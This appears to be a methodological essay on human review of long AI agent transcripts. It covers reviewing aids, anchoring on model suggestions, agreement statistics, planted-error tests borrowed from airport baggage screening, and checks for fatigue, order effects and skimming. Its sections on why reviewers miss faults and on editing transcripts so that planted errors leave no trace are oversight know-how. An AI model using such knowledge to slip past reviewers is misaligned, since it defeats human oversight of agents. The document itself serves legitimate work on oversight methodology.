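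*From Watching to Steering* (2026) came a little closer to testing grading. It compared VibeTrace, which displays the work of coding agents visually, with the ordinary terminal view. Participants saw ten excerpts from real coding sessions and answered one multiple-choice question about each, on what had happened, where an error was or what had caused it. They got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the terminal view. Grading a transcript is harder than answering these questions, because the grader has no list of possible answers to show what to look for and doesn't know whether there is an error at all.

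Atlas, which displays a run as a tree of pursued and rejected directions, is the only one of these tools tested on long research runs. Suh and colleagues had 14 researchers review two such runs, one with Atlas and one with a standard workspace for chat and files. Both workspaces included the full transcript. With Atlas, the researchers gave higher ratings for how well they could see the agent's decisions, understand its outputs and connect the work to the research goal. They also reported a much lower workload.

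A lower workload is valuable in itself to someone who has to review for several days. But a researcher who finds the decisions clear may still grade them incorrectly. In the browser study, people felt surer of their verdicts but caught no more errors.

### Three ways of helping annotators

Projects that label long transcripts also use aids, and these differ in how much of the judgement they leave to people.

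For *SearchAuditor*, Claude Opus 4.6 received the question, the agent's wrong answer, the correct answer and the whole transcript. It marked a few regions where the decisive error might be and gave its reasons and a suggested cause. A human annotator then checked the regions and could move the error to an earlier step, change the cause or discard the proposal.

This greatly reduces the reading for transcripts that average 65,100 tokens, but an annotator who begins with the marked regions may never reach an error outside them. The model also has the correct answer when it makes its proposals, so it can mark the step where the agent passed over that answer, even if the agent had no good reason to prefer it then. Under the guidelines, annotators were not to use the correct answer to justify a label, but the proposals they worked from might already reflect it.

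In *Failure as a Process*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a complete draft annotation with supporting evidence. The draft included the step with the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered and the first visible sign of trouble. Two people then started from the same draft and separately reviewed the whole transcript, checked the evidence and settled every label.

*LongRCA Bench* gave its model the smallest role, which was to describe what happened in each part of the run without suggesting what had gone wrong. Annotators had to support their labels with passages from the original transcript.

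| Project | What the model supplied | Annotators per run | Average length of a run | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SearchAuditor* | Likely error regions with suggested causes | One | 73 messages | Unknown, because nobody labelled a run twice |
| *Failure as a Process* | A complete draft annotation | Two, with the same draft | 42 steps for failed runs | Kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 |
| *LongRCA Bench* | Factual descriptions without verdicts | Mostly one, sometimes two or three | 156 steps | Same step in 40.3% of pairs, more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% |

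The figures are not comparable enough to show that a full draft makes people twice as reliable as a factual summary. The kappas for the three points in time are weighted, which gives partial credit to near misses, whereas the 40.3% counts only exact matches. The runs behind the kappas were also about a quarter as long as those behind the 40.3%, and half of their decisive errors came by step 7, so annotators had less room to disagree. Many *LongRCA Bench* runs involved several agents that passed instructions to one another, and two annotators chose the same step in 59% of pairs when they blamed the same agent but in 3.8% when they blamed different agents. Finally, none of the projects had a comparison group that labelled the same runs without the aid.

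Factual descriptions don't guarantee a full reading either. The *LongRCA Bench* transcripts average about 182,000 characters, or roughly 30,000 words, which would take about two hours to read, but annotators typically finished in 30 to 40 minutes. They must have skimmed much of the text or relied on the descriptions to decide what to open, so they were less likely to see an event that a description left out.

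### Why a shared draft raises agreement

Two annotators who start from the same draft labels will often agree because both accepted them. Their agreement is then weaker evidence that the labels are right, because it partly reflects how willing they are to accept drafts.

A simple invented example shows how large the effect can be. Two annotators look for the decisive step in a set of failed runs. Working alone, each finds the right step 60% of the time, and when they are wrong they never pick the same step. They therefore agree only when both are right, in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of runs. When both are given the same draft label, each accepts it in 80% of runs, whether or not it is right, and otherwise works alone as before.

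| Condition | Annotator is right | Annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| No draft | 60% | 36% |
| Draft right in 40% of runs | 44% | 73% |
| Draft right in 60% of runs | 60% | 77% |
| Draft right in 80% of runs | 76% | 81% |

Every draft at least doubles agreement, including the one that makes the annotators less accurate. A bad draft and a good one differ by 32 percentage points in accuracy but by only eight in agreement, so it is hard to tell them apart from agreement alone.

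The model doesn't account for real annotators being more likely to reject a wrong draft label than a right one. The annotators in *Failure as a Process* also had to read the evidence, and their labels may be very good, but their high kappas aren't strong evidence of that. A third annotator who labels some of the runs without seeing the draft would provide better evidence.

*SearchAuditor* includes such a check for another part of the work, in which a language model graded repairs proposed by other models. An independent annotator graded 872 items without seeing the model's verdicts or reasons, and the two agreed on 91.6% (kappa 0.71). Because the annotator couldn't have copied the model, this agreement is better evidence of the model's reliability than equally high agreement from people correcting its output would be.

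### How strongly suggestions pull people

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, especially if it is plausible, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled the themes in short excerpts from community conversations. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw a list of labels suggested by a language model, with or without a note that AI had produced them, and others saw the suggested labels already highlighted.

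The workers followed the suggestions closely enough to change the overall distribution of labels. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and the labels that at least three of them chose overlapped more with the model's when the workers had seen its suggestions. Workers with suggestions were also more confident on the whole, but they took longer. They spent 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 54 seconds without any, though they also answered an extra question about the quality of the suggestions, which may account for the difference.

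The workers seem to have read the texts and understood the task, but often found the suggested labels acceptable, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main explanation. They failed about 12% of the questions that checked whether they understood the task, and suggestions didn't reliably change that rate. Many excerpts have more than one reasonable label, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the labels worse.

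When Schroeder and colleagues scored models against labels that people had made with a model's help, the models' measured performance rose significantly. A team will likewise overrate a scanner if it lets reviewers correct the scanner's labels and then scores the scanner against the corrected labels.

A much smaller trial found weaker signs of anchoring. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators corrected a model's emotion labels for 40 short texts, agreeing with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When they labelled texts without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The team then went back to showing the model's labels. The trial was too small to rule out strong anchoring, but it suggests that the effect varies in strength and that making a first judgement blind can add a lot of time.

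It is uncertain how far this applies to experts grading transcripts. Experts know the subject better than crowdworkers and have a duty to check, which should help them resist a wrong suggestion. But a crowdworker can reread a few sentences in seconds, while a reviewer may need an hour to check one proposed verdict against the turns around it, and the longer a check takes, the more tempting it is to accept a plausible suggestion. Grading research decisions, like labelling themes, also often allows several defensible answers, so a suggestion can easily influence which one the reviewer chooses.

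### The missing experiment

None of these studies had experts grade the same decisions from a raw transcript, from a timeline with links to the turns, and from a summary. An experiment that did so would show whether the format changes the verdicts and whether any change improves them.

A crossover design suits the question because each reviewer uses all three formats, so differences between strict and lenient reviewers largely cancel out. Reviewers can't grade the same run twice without remembering it, so each format has to come with a different run. With three runs, three groups of reviewers would work as follows:

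| Group | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw transcript | Timeline | Summary |
| 2 | Timeline | Summary | Raw transcript |
| 3 | Summary | Raw transcript | Timeline |

Every run then appears in every format. Half of each group should review the runs from A to C and the other half from C to A, because people may grade differently once they have seen a summary or grown tired.

The reviewers would first look for faulty decisions themselves, since finding them is much of the difficulty in a long transcript. They would then grade a fixed list of about 20 decisions per run, some sound and some faulty, and give a confidence rating for each. They would receive the list only after their own search, because having it earlier would help them find the faulty decisions and make the raw transcript look easier to use than it is.

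The reference grades should come from a separate panel of experts who have time to read the whole record and don't see the timeline or the summary. Otherwise, the grades will be biased towards whichever aid the panel used. The panel should grade each decision before reading about its outcome. If the panel can't agree on a grade, the experimenters should report that decision separately and not force a single answer.

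The panel also needs an exact definition of a fault, because two careful experts could disagree if they define it differently. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to locate where the error began in failed runs that people had already labelled. In 37 of 88 runs, the model placed the origin earlier than the step people had marked as decisive. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since the model looked for the first departure that led to the failure, while the human label marked the step whose correction would have prevented it.

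Time is the hardest thing to make fair when comparing formats, because a 300,000-token transcript takes 16 hours to read and a summary of it takes less than one. Giving every reviewer four hours per run would answer the practical question of which format leads to the best verdicts in a fixed amount of time. Four hours is also plausible, since the two researchers in interviews by Suh and colleagues whose agents ran for up to 19 hours or more reported spending at least two hours making sense of a run.

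The experiment would mainly measure the share of faulty decisions reviewers caught and the share of sound decisions they wrongly criticised. Comparing the two would show whether a format helps reviewers tell faulty decisions from sound ones or just makes them more lenient. The experiment should also record how often reviewers opened the original turns and how confident they were when they were wrong.

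Such an experiment needs more people than the existing studies had. Suppose that reviewers catch 60% of faulty decisions with the raw transcript and 75% with the timeline, and that each run contains eight faulty decisions. Verdicts by the same person or on the same decision resemble one another, which might double the variance. Under those assumptions, an experiment with 12 reviewers would have about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically reliable difference, and one with 36 would have nearly a four-in-five chance. Thirty-six reviewers would need 432 hours in total to review three runs each, and a panel of three would need another 144 hours just to read the transcripts. That is a lot of work, but the annotators in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* spent 346 hours on much shorter runs.

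*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that would show reviewers of agent-written code the changes alone, the raw transcript, or short pieces of evidence extracted from the transcript. Each piece of evidence would cite its place in the transcript, separate what the agent claimed from what its tools returned, and state whether a passing test belonged to the project or was one the agent had written for itself.

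The planned study will mainly measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes, because overall accuracy can hide this error. It will also measure comprehension, time and whether reviewers' confidence matches their correctness. These measures address the main weaknesses of the earlier interface studies. They still leave a gap for research grading, because a code change can be judged right or wrong regardless of how the agent arrived at it, while a dropped hypothesis can't. The plan also doesn't include a timeline.

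### When to show the aids

Until someone runs that experiment, teams should decide when to show reviewers each aid based on what it contains.

Reviewers need navigation aids before they give a verdict, because they can't cover a very long run without them. These aids include event markers, turn numbers and factual entries for each decision point. They can hide things, as the *LongRCA Bench* reading times suggest, but they contain no proposed grade. Judgments of the agent's work, including ticks for requirements that the agent reports having met and regions that a model has marked as errors, should stay hidden until the reviewer has given a verdict.

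Showing reviewers a proposed verdict while they grade makes sense for claims that are quick to check. If a model flags "the agent never ran the tests", a reviewer can confirm it from the log in a minute or two and loses little by seeing the flag first. For a question such as whether the agent gave up on a method too early, the suggestion is likely to influence the reviewer's answer, and checking it properly takes about as long as grading the decision from scratch. Telling reviewers that the suggestion comes from AI is unlikely to solve this, since the crowdworkers found suggestions about equally helpful with and without such a notice.

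For these harder decisions, reviewers should see the model's opinion after they have given their own. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what short texts reveal about their writers, annotators see the model's labels only after making a first judgement. This keeps the human labels independent, and the model can still catch what people miss. In several cases the model correctly identified examples that people had overlooked, such as a remark that some food didn't look vegetarian. The project didn't compare this order with any other, so it shows that the procedure is workable but not how much anchoring it prevents.

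In a transcript review, the reviewer would enter a grade, a confidence rating and the turns the grade is based on. The software would lock these entries, then show the model's flags, including any for decisions the reviewer hadn't listed. If considering the model's view takes five minutes per decision, 30 decisions would add two and a half hours to the 27 hours of reading.

When two people grade a run, both should finish their first verdicts before either sees the flags, so that the flags can't cause them to agree. If that isn't practical, one of them should grade without the flags throughout.

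Reviewers may change a grade after seeing the flags, but the record should keep both grades and the reason for the change. A good reason is that the reviewer missed or misread a turn. If the reviewer can't point to such a turn and was just persuaded by the model's argument, the team should keep the first grade and ask someone else to look at the decision.

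## Testing whether fatigue or skimming has changed the grades

Even with a sensible schedule, grades can depend on how tired or hurried the reviewers were. The organiser can test for this by planting known errors in the transcripts, varying the order of reading, or recording what reviewers open. The evidence on planted errors comes mostly from airport baggage screening, and the evidence on order comes from short grading tasks. Research on agent transcripts has mainly contributed ways to create errors, which researchers developed to test language models rather than people.

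### How airports plant threats

Real bombs and guns are so rare at airport checkpoints that nobody could judge a baggage screener by how many they catch. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a threat into the image of a passenger's bag. Airports do this for 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. The software records every hit and miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low.

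Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years to find how many a screener has to see before the hit rate reliably separates better screeners from worse ones. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people, which is enough for a rough comparison. Reaching it took 93 projected threats per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. A reliability of 0.9, the ideal when a score affects someone's job, took 357 in the first half-year and 728 in the last. No screener saw that many in the last half-year.

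The numbers rose because the average hit rate climbed to around 90%, which left little room for differences between screeners. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise images that the airport reused.

The hit rate also predicted how well screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items on average. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching an item, which would raise the catch rate from 79% to about 85%.

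Projected threats can reveal fatigue too, if there are enough of them. The airport trial mentioned earlier (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*) found the decline with fast-moving bags using about 287 projected threats for each of 22 screeners, or 6,300 in all. (The relevant coefficient in the paper's text has a sign that would mean the opposite, but this is probably a misprint, since the abstract and the results both describe a decline under high load.) An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez similarly found that when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 87% after half an hour.

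### Planted errors in an agent's research

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to transcript review in *DiscoveryAgent*. They had language models propose 75 false changes to a paper that an agent had written about its research on protein mutations. After removing the easy ones, the duplicates and those that nobody could be expected to find, they inserted the remaining 36. Eight machine-learning researchers then had an hour each to find errors.

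Four of the researchers had the paper and the code but could not use AI, and together they found one planted error. The other four also had the agent's research records and could question an AI agent about them. They found an average of 3.5 planted errors each.

The low scores make it hard to measure fatigue this way, because a reviewer who catches almost nothing when fresh can't do noticeably worse when tired. Airports have the opposite problem when screeners catch nearly everything. An organiser should therefore test the planted errors on rested reviewers and keep a set of which they catch about 80%, so that scores have room to fall.

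False alarms are harder to count. The researchers with only the paper and code reported 21 problems, of which 20 matched no planted error. Some of those 20 reports may have been wrong, but others may have identified real faults in the agent's paper, so the organiser has to check such reports before counting them against the reviewer.

The answer key can also be wrong. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), which injected rule violations into valid agent transcripts, reports a defect in its earlier key. Its newer key includes a transcript only if separately written programs find exactly the intended violations. No program can check research judgement this way, so at least two experts should grade both the original and planted versions of each decision before the test begins.

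### Planting a flawed decision

In short runs, researchers create an error and let the agent carry on. *Who&When Pro* (2026), a collection of 12,326 failed runs, repeats a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and introduces an error there. According to Xu and Gao's *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), it introduces the error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at that step, then resuming the run. The later turns fit the error because the agent wrote them after making it.

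This takes a lot of agent time on a long research run. If the organiser introduces an error on the second day of a six-day run, the agent has to do four more days of work, and it may notice the error and fix it. *VERSE* (2026) reports injecting 3,868 single faults into 297 successful runs, and only 35.7% of the faults made the run fail.

According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps only the planted errors that make the agent fail. A test of graders should also keep the harmless ones, because a careless decision is still careless if the agent was lucky. If every planted error caused a failure, reviewers could find the errors by working back from the failure.

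Clues in the transcript can also reveal a planted error. Xu and Gao trained a simple program that judged each step by the words in its reasoning, without comparing it with other steps. In *Who&When Pro*, the program found the planted error in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another. In the first system, the agent's visible reasoning also stopped at the planted error in all but one run. People may not notice the same clues, but a reviewer who has seen several planted errors could learn to recognise them.

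Airport screeners have this problem too. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate 600 TIP images. About a third looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A later experiment by the same researchers, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), found that screeners missed fewer of the threats that lay at an odd angle to the other objects. This inflated the airport's overall hit rate by only about one percentage point. The more serious risk is that screeners start looking for odd images instead of threats.

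For a long transcript, it is cheaper to leave the agent's decision alone and change the evidence behind it. Suppose that an agent drops a method after a test on 2,000 examples, and experts agree that this was reasonable. The organiser changes the test to 20 examples. The agent now drops the method on very weak evidence, but the later turns still make sense because it still dropped the method. Nobody has tested this procedure on reviewers, but it could work as follows:

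1. Choose a decision that the rest of the transcript seldom mentions.
2. Change the number in the script and in the tool's output.
3. Make the results fit. An accuracy of 61.3% is impossible with 20 examples, and the test would have finished much sooner.
4. Search the whole record for other traces of the original test, including sub-agents' reports, compaction notes and drafts of the paper.
5. Rebuild any timeline or summary from the edited transcript.
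6. Ask someone who hasn't seen the original to look for signs of editing.

A fault of omission is easier to plant. The organiser edits an early plan to say that the agent will run a check it never ran, and adds the same promise to any later notes that restate the plan. An expert would probably need an hour or two for each planted error, mostly for the search in step 4.

The organiser must keep the original transcript and grade the agent only on that. Reviewers should know beforehand that some transcripts contain planted errors, and learn afterwards which ones.

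### How planted errors change reviewers' behaviour

Planting errors makes faults more common. If three of a transcript's 30 decisions are faulty and the organiser plants errors in six more, the share of faulty decisions rises from 10% to 30%. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so reviewers will probably catch more faults in the test than in their usual work. Airports want this effect, since TIP is partly meant to keep screeners alert. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found that changing how often threats appeared changed how readily screeners reported them.

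The catch rate for planted errors is therefore likely to overstate how well reviewers perform. Comparing the first and second halves of a session is safer, as long as both halves contain the same share of faults. Planted errors should also be spread over the run, so that reviewers don't come to expect them at a certain stage. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes a simple method of choosing steps at random and then sorting the runs by whether the error falls in the first, middle or final third.

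Airports tell screeners immediately whether they have found a projected threat. A review organiser who is using planted errors to measure reviewers' performance should give feedback only after all the grades are in, because earlier feedback would teach reviewers what the planted errors look like.

### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose that reviewers catch 80% of planted errors in the first half of their sessions and 65% in the second. The organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall with a test at the usual 5% level. The number of planted errors needed in each half is:

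n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.80, p₂ is 0.65 and p̄ is their average, 0.725. The formula gives:

n = (1.238 + 0.524)² ÷ 0.15² = 138

The test therefore needs 276 planted errors. A 16-hour transcript might hold six and still be plausible, with three for each half of the sessions. The table shows how much reading this would take, assuming 22 working hours per transcript.

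| Fall in catches | Planted errors in each half | Readings of a transcript | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 294 | 98 | 2,156 |
| 80% to 65% | 138 | 46 | 1,012 |
| 80% to 50% | 39 | 13 | 286 |

Several reviewers can read the same edited transcript, so the organiser doesn't have to prepare 276 different errors. But with only six errors, three early in the session and three late, the result would depend heavily on whether the late ones happened to be harder to spot. Each error should come early in a session for some reviewers and late for others.

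The calculation also treats every catch or miss as independent, which is too optimistic. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model checked 24 flawed prediction models three times each, and the three checks always agreed, so the 72 results counted as only 24. Reviewers of the same transcript won't agree that closely, but if their agreement doubled the variance, the test would need 276 planted errors in each half.

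Comparing how many early and late planted errors a reviewer catches can't show fatigue in a review of only a few transcripts. With one reviewer and six planted errors, even the most extreme result, catching all three early errors and missing all three late ones, is not statistically significant (p = 0.10 on Fisher's exact test).

Six planted errors can still expose a very poor reading, because a reviewer who normally catches 80% would miss all six only about once in 16,000 reviews. Catching all six is less informative, because the reviewer's true catch rate could still be as low as 61% (at 95% confidence).

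### Separating a tired reviewer from a worse agent

A team that doesn't want to edit transcripts can look for patterns in the grades. Suppose grades average 3.9 out of 5 in the first quarter of a transcript and 3.2 in the last. The reviewer may have become harsher as they tired, or the agent may have made worse decisions, for instance because compactions had removed part of its plan. If everyone reads from start to finish, each reviewer reaches the agent's late work after the same amount of reading, so adding reviewers will make the averages more precise but won't show which explanation is right.

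The organiser can separate the effect of fatigue from changes in the agent's work by giving two reviewers different breaks. In a 300,000-token transcript with 640 turns, an 80-minute session covers about 54 turns. One reviewer could stop after turns 54 and 108, while the other starts with a half-length session and stops after turns 27 and 81. Turn 53 then comes at the end of the first reviewer's session but in the middle of the second reviewer's. If the first reviewer is consistently harsher at the ends of sessions and the second isn't harsher on the same turns, the agent's work can't be the reason. The test requires no extra reading if two people are reviewing the run anyway. It doesn't detect tiredness that builds up over several days, because both reviewers still reach the last turns on the last day.

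Teams with several transcripts can also give them to reviewers in different orders. Sub-agents' transcripts are suitable as well, because each starts from its own instruction. The organiser then fits a regression such as:

grade = transcript + reviewer + a × place in the queue + b × minutes since the last break

The first two terms account for differences in transcript quality and reviewer strictness. Grades fall as reviewers work through the queue if a is negative, and as they go longer without a break if b is negative. Buser and colleagues used a similar model for the airport trial and also included the day of the study. That was useful because hit rates rose over the four months, which could have hidden some of the effect of fatigue.

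A single slope can miss a change in standards. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* describes an experiment in which 240 people scored five items, with two people for each of the 120 possible orders. The two worst items scored lower when they came late, and the best item scored higher. People seem to have scored cautiously at first and used more of the scale once they knew the range of quality. These shifts partly cancel in an average, so an organiser should also check whether the gap between good and bad grades widens as grading goes on.

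Order effects also take a lot of data to detect. The university graders described earlier gave marks about 0.2 standard deviations lower to the assignments they graded late. Detecting a shift that size takes about 393 grades from each half of the queue, or about 26 readings in total with 30 graded decisions each. A small team can still randomise the order so that an undetected shift doesn't always count against the same transcripts.

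If the grading is already finished, shuffling the data is an easy check. *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) used it on grades that students gave one another's project presentations. The paper compared the share of top marks at each position in the order with the average from 100 random shuffles and found no reliable difference. With at most 12 projects in a session, the test could easily have missed a small effect. It also couldn't separate the effect of a project's position from the effect of its quality.

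### Grading the same passage twice

The earlier reading schedule has reviewers regrade one or two old decisions to see whether their standard has moved. To measure how far it has moved, the organiser needs to have them regrade more decisions, several days later. With 20 decisions on a five-point scale, and a standard deviation of 0.8 points in the differences between old and new grades, the average shift has a margin of error of nearly 0.4 points. The check would therefore detect a shift of half a point but not a tenth. Regrading all 20 would take 18 hours at the earlier estimate of 54 minutes per decision in the TabPFN run.

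Reviewers may remember their first grade, which makes them look more consistent than they are. By the second grading they also know how the run ended, so a harsher grade may reflect hindsight rather than fatigue. The organiser can largely cancel out the effect of hindsight by choosing ten decisions that the reviewer first graded at the start of a session and repeating them at the end of one, and choosing another ten first graded at the end and repeating them at the start. Hindsight affects both groups, so if the reviewer is harsher at the end of sessions in both, fatigue is the more likely cause.

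### What a reading record can prove

Software can record which turns a reviewer opened, for how long, and whether the reviewer reached them by scrolling, searching or following a link. Each verdict should also cite the turns it is based on. In this hypothetical record, a reviewer has graded an agent's decision at turn 195 to drop its second method.

| Turn | Words | Time open | Words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
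| 14, the plan | 1,500 | Never opened | – |
| 188, a log with a memory warning | 3,000 | 15 seconds | 12,000 |
| 191, the failed run | 1,200 | 6 minutes | 200 |
| 195, the decision | 900 | 4 minutes | 225 |

The reviewer can't have compared the decision with the plan at turn 14, unless a summary or a later turn repeated the plan. The reviewer also can't have read the whole log at turn 188, but may have found the warning by searching. The times for the other two turns are long enough for reading, but the reviewer may not have been paying attention.

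A reading record is much better evidence that someone didn't read a passage than that they did, because people can look at something without noticing it. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, people whose minds wandered missed targets in plain view. Shorter reading times don't prove carelessness, since the English mammogram readers sped up without catching a smaller share of cancers.

Eye tracking gives more detail than a log of opened pages, which records only that a reader visited a page. It showed where on the page Duggan and Payne's skimmers spent their time. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-tracking experiments on how, when and why people make errors in baggage searches. Eye tracking can distinguish threats that a screener never looked at from those they looked at but failed to recognise. However, even a perfect record of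 where someone looked doesn't show what they understood.

Once the software exists, recording takes almost no time. Checking the citations takes about eight minutes for a turn of 1,850 words, so ten cited turns of that length would take an hour and twenty minutes. The checker should look for citations that don't support the verdict and for important turns that the reviewer never opened. If the verdict is that the agent failed to do something, the reviewer should cite the search they ran for it, as in the summary entries described earlier.

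If the organiser rewards reviewers for meeting a measure of reading, they will aim to meet it. Someone whose pay depends on opening 90% of the turns can click through them in a few minutes, and someone who must cite three turns per verdict can pick two of them at random. It is better to set no target, tell reviewers what the software records, and use those records to choose passages for a second reader.

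### What a published review should report

Readers of a published review can't repeat these checks, but they can judge the grades better if the review includes the following:

- **Share of the transcript opened.** Give separate figures for the orchestrator and the sub-agents, and state how many turns stayed open long enough for someone to read them.
- **Hours per reader.** A total for the whole team can hide one reader who did most of the work in a single long day.
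- **Aids and when reviewers saw them.** A summary or draft label matters more if the reviewer saw it before giving a grade.
- **Order.** State the order of reading, the order of grading, and whether reviewers knew the outcome when they graded.
- **Agreement on a re-read sample.** Include the number of decisions, how the team chose them, and whether the second reader had seen the first grades or the same draft.

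The last item should also state what the readers agreed about. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a kappa of 0.929 for people classifying the causes of failures in software tasks, including whether the task itself was defective. Agreeing on the exact faulty step is harder. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), Shen, Tang and colleagues found that language models from different developers chose the same step in only 21 of 57 cases.

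An invented report on one transcript could read:

> One reviewer spent 22 hours on the transcript over four days, with event markers and keyword search available throughout. The reviewer opened 590 of the orchestrator's 640 turns, 410 of them for long enough to read, and 12 of the 30 sub-agent transcripts. The reviewer read in order, gave provisional grades before reading about outcomes, and settled the grades in random order at the end of each day. The reviewer saw a model's flags only after entering first grades, and then changed three of the 30 grades. A second reviewer regraded 12 randomly chosen decisions without seeing the first grades or the flags, and gave the same grade for nine.

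Nine matches out of 12 is compatible with a true agreement rate between about 43% and 95%. The 18 sub-agent transcripts that nobody opened are a more definite limit, because the review can't support any claim about decisions the agents made there.
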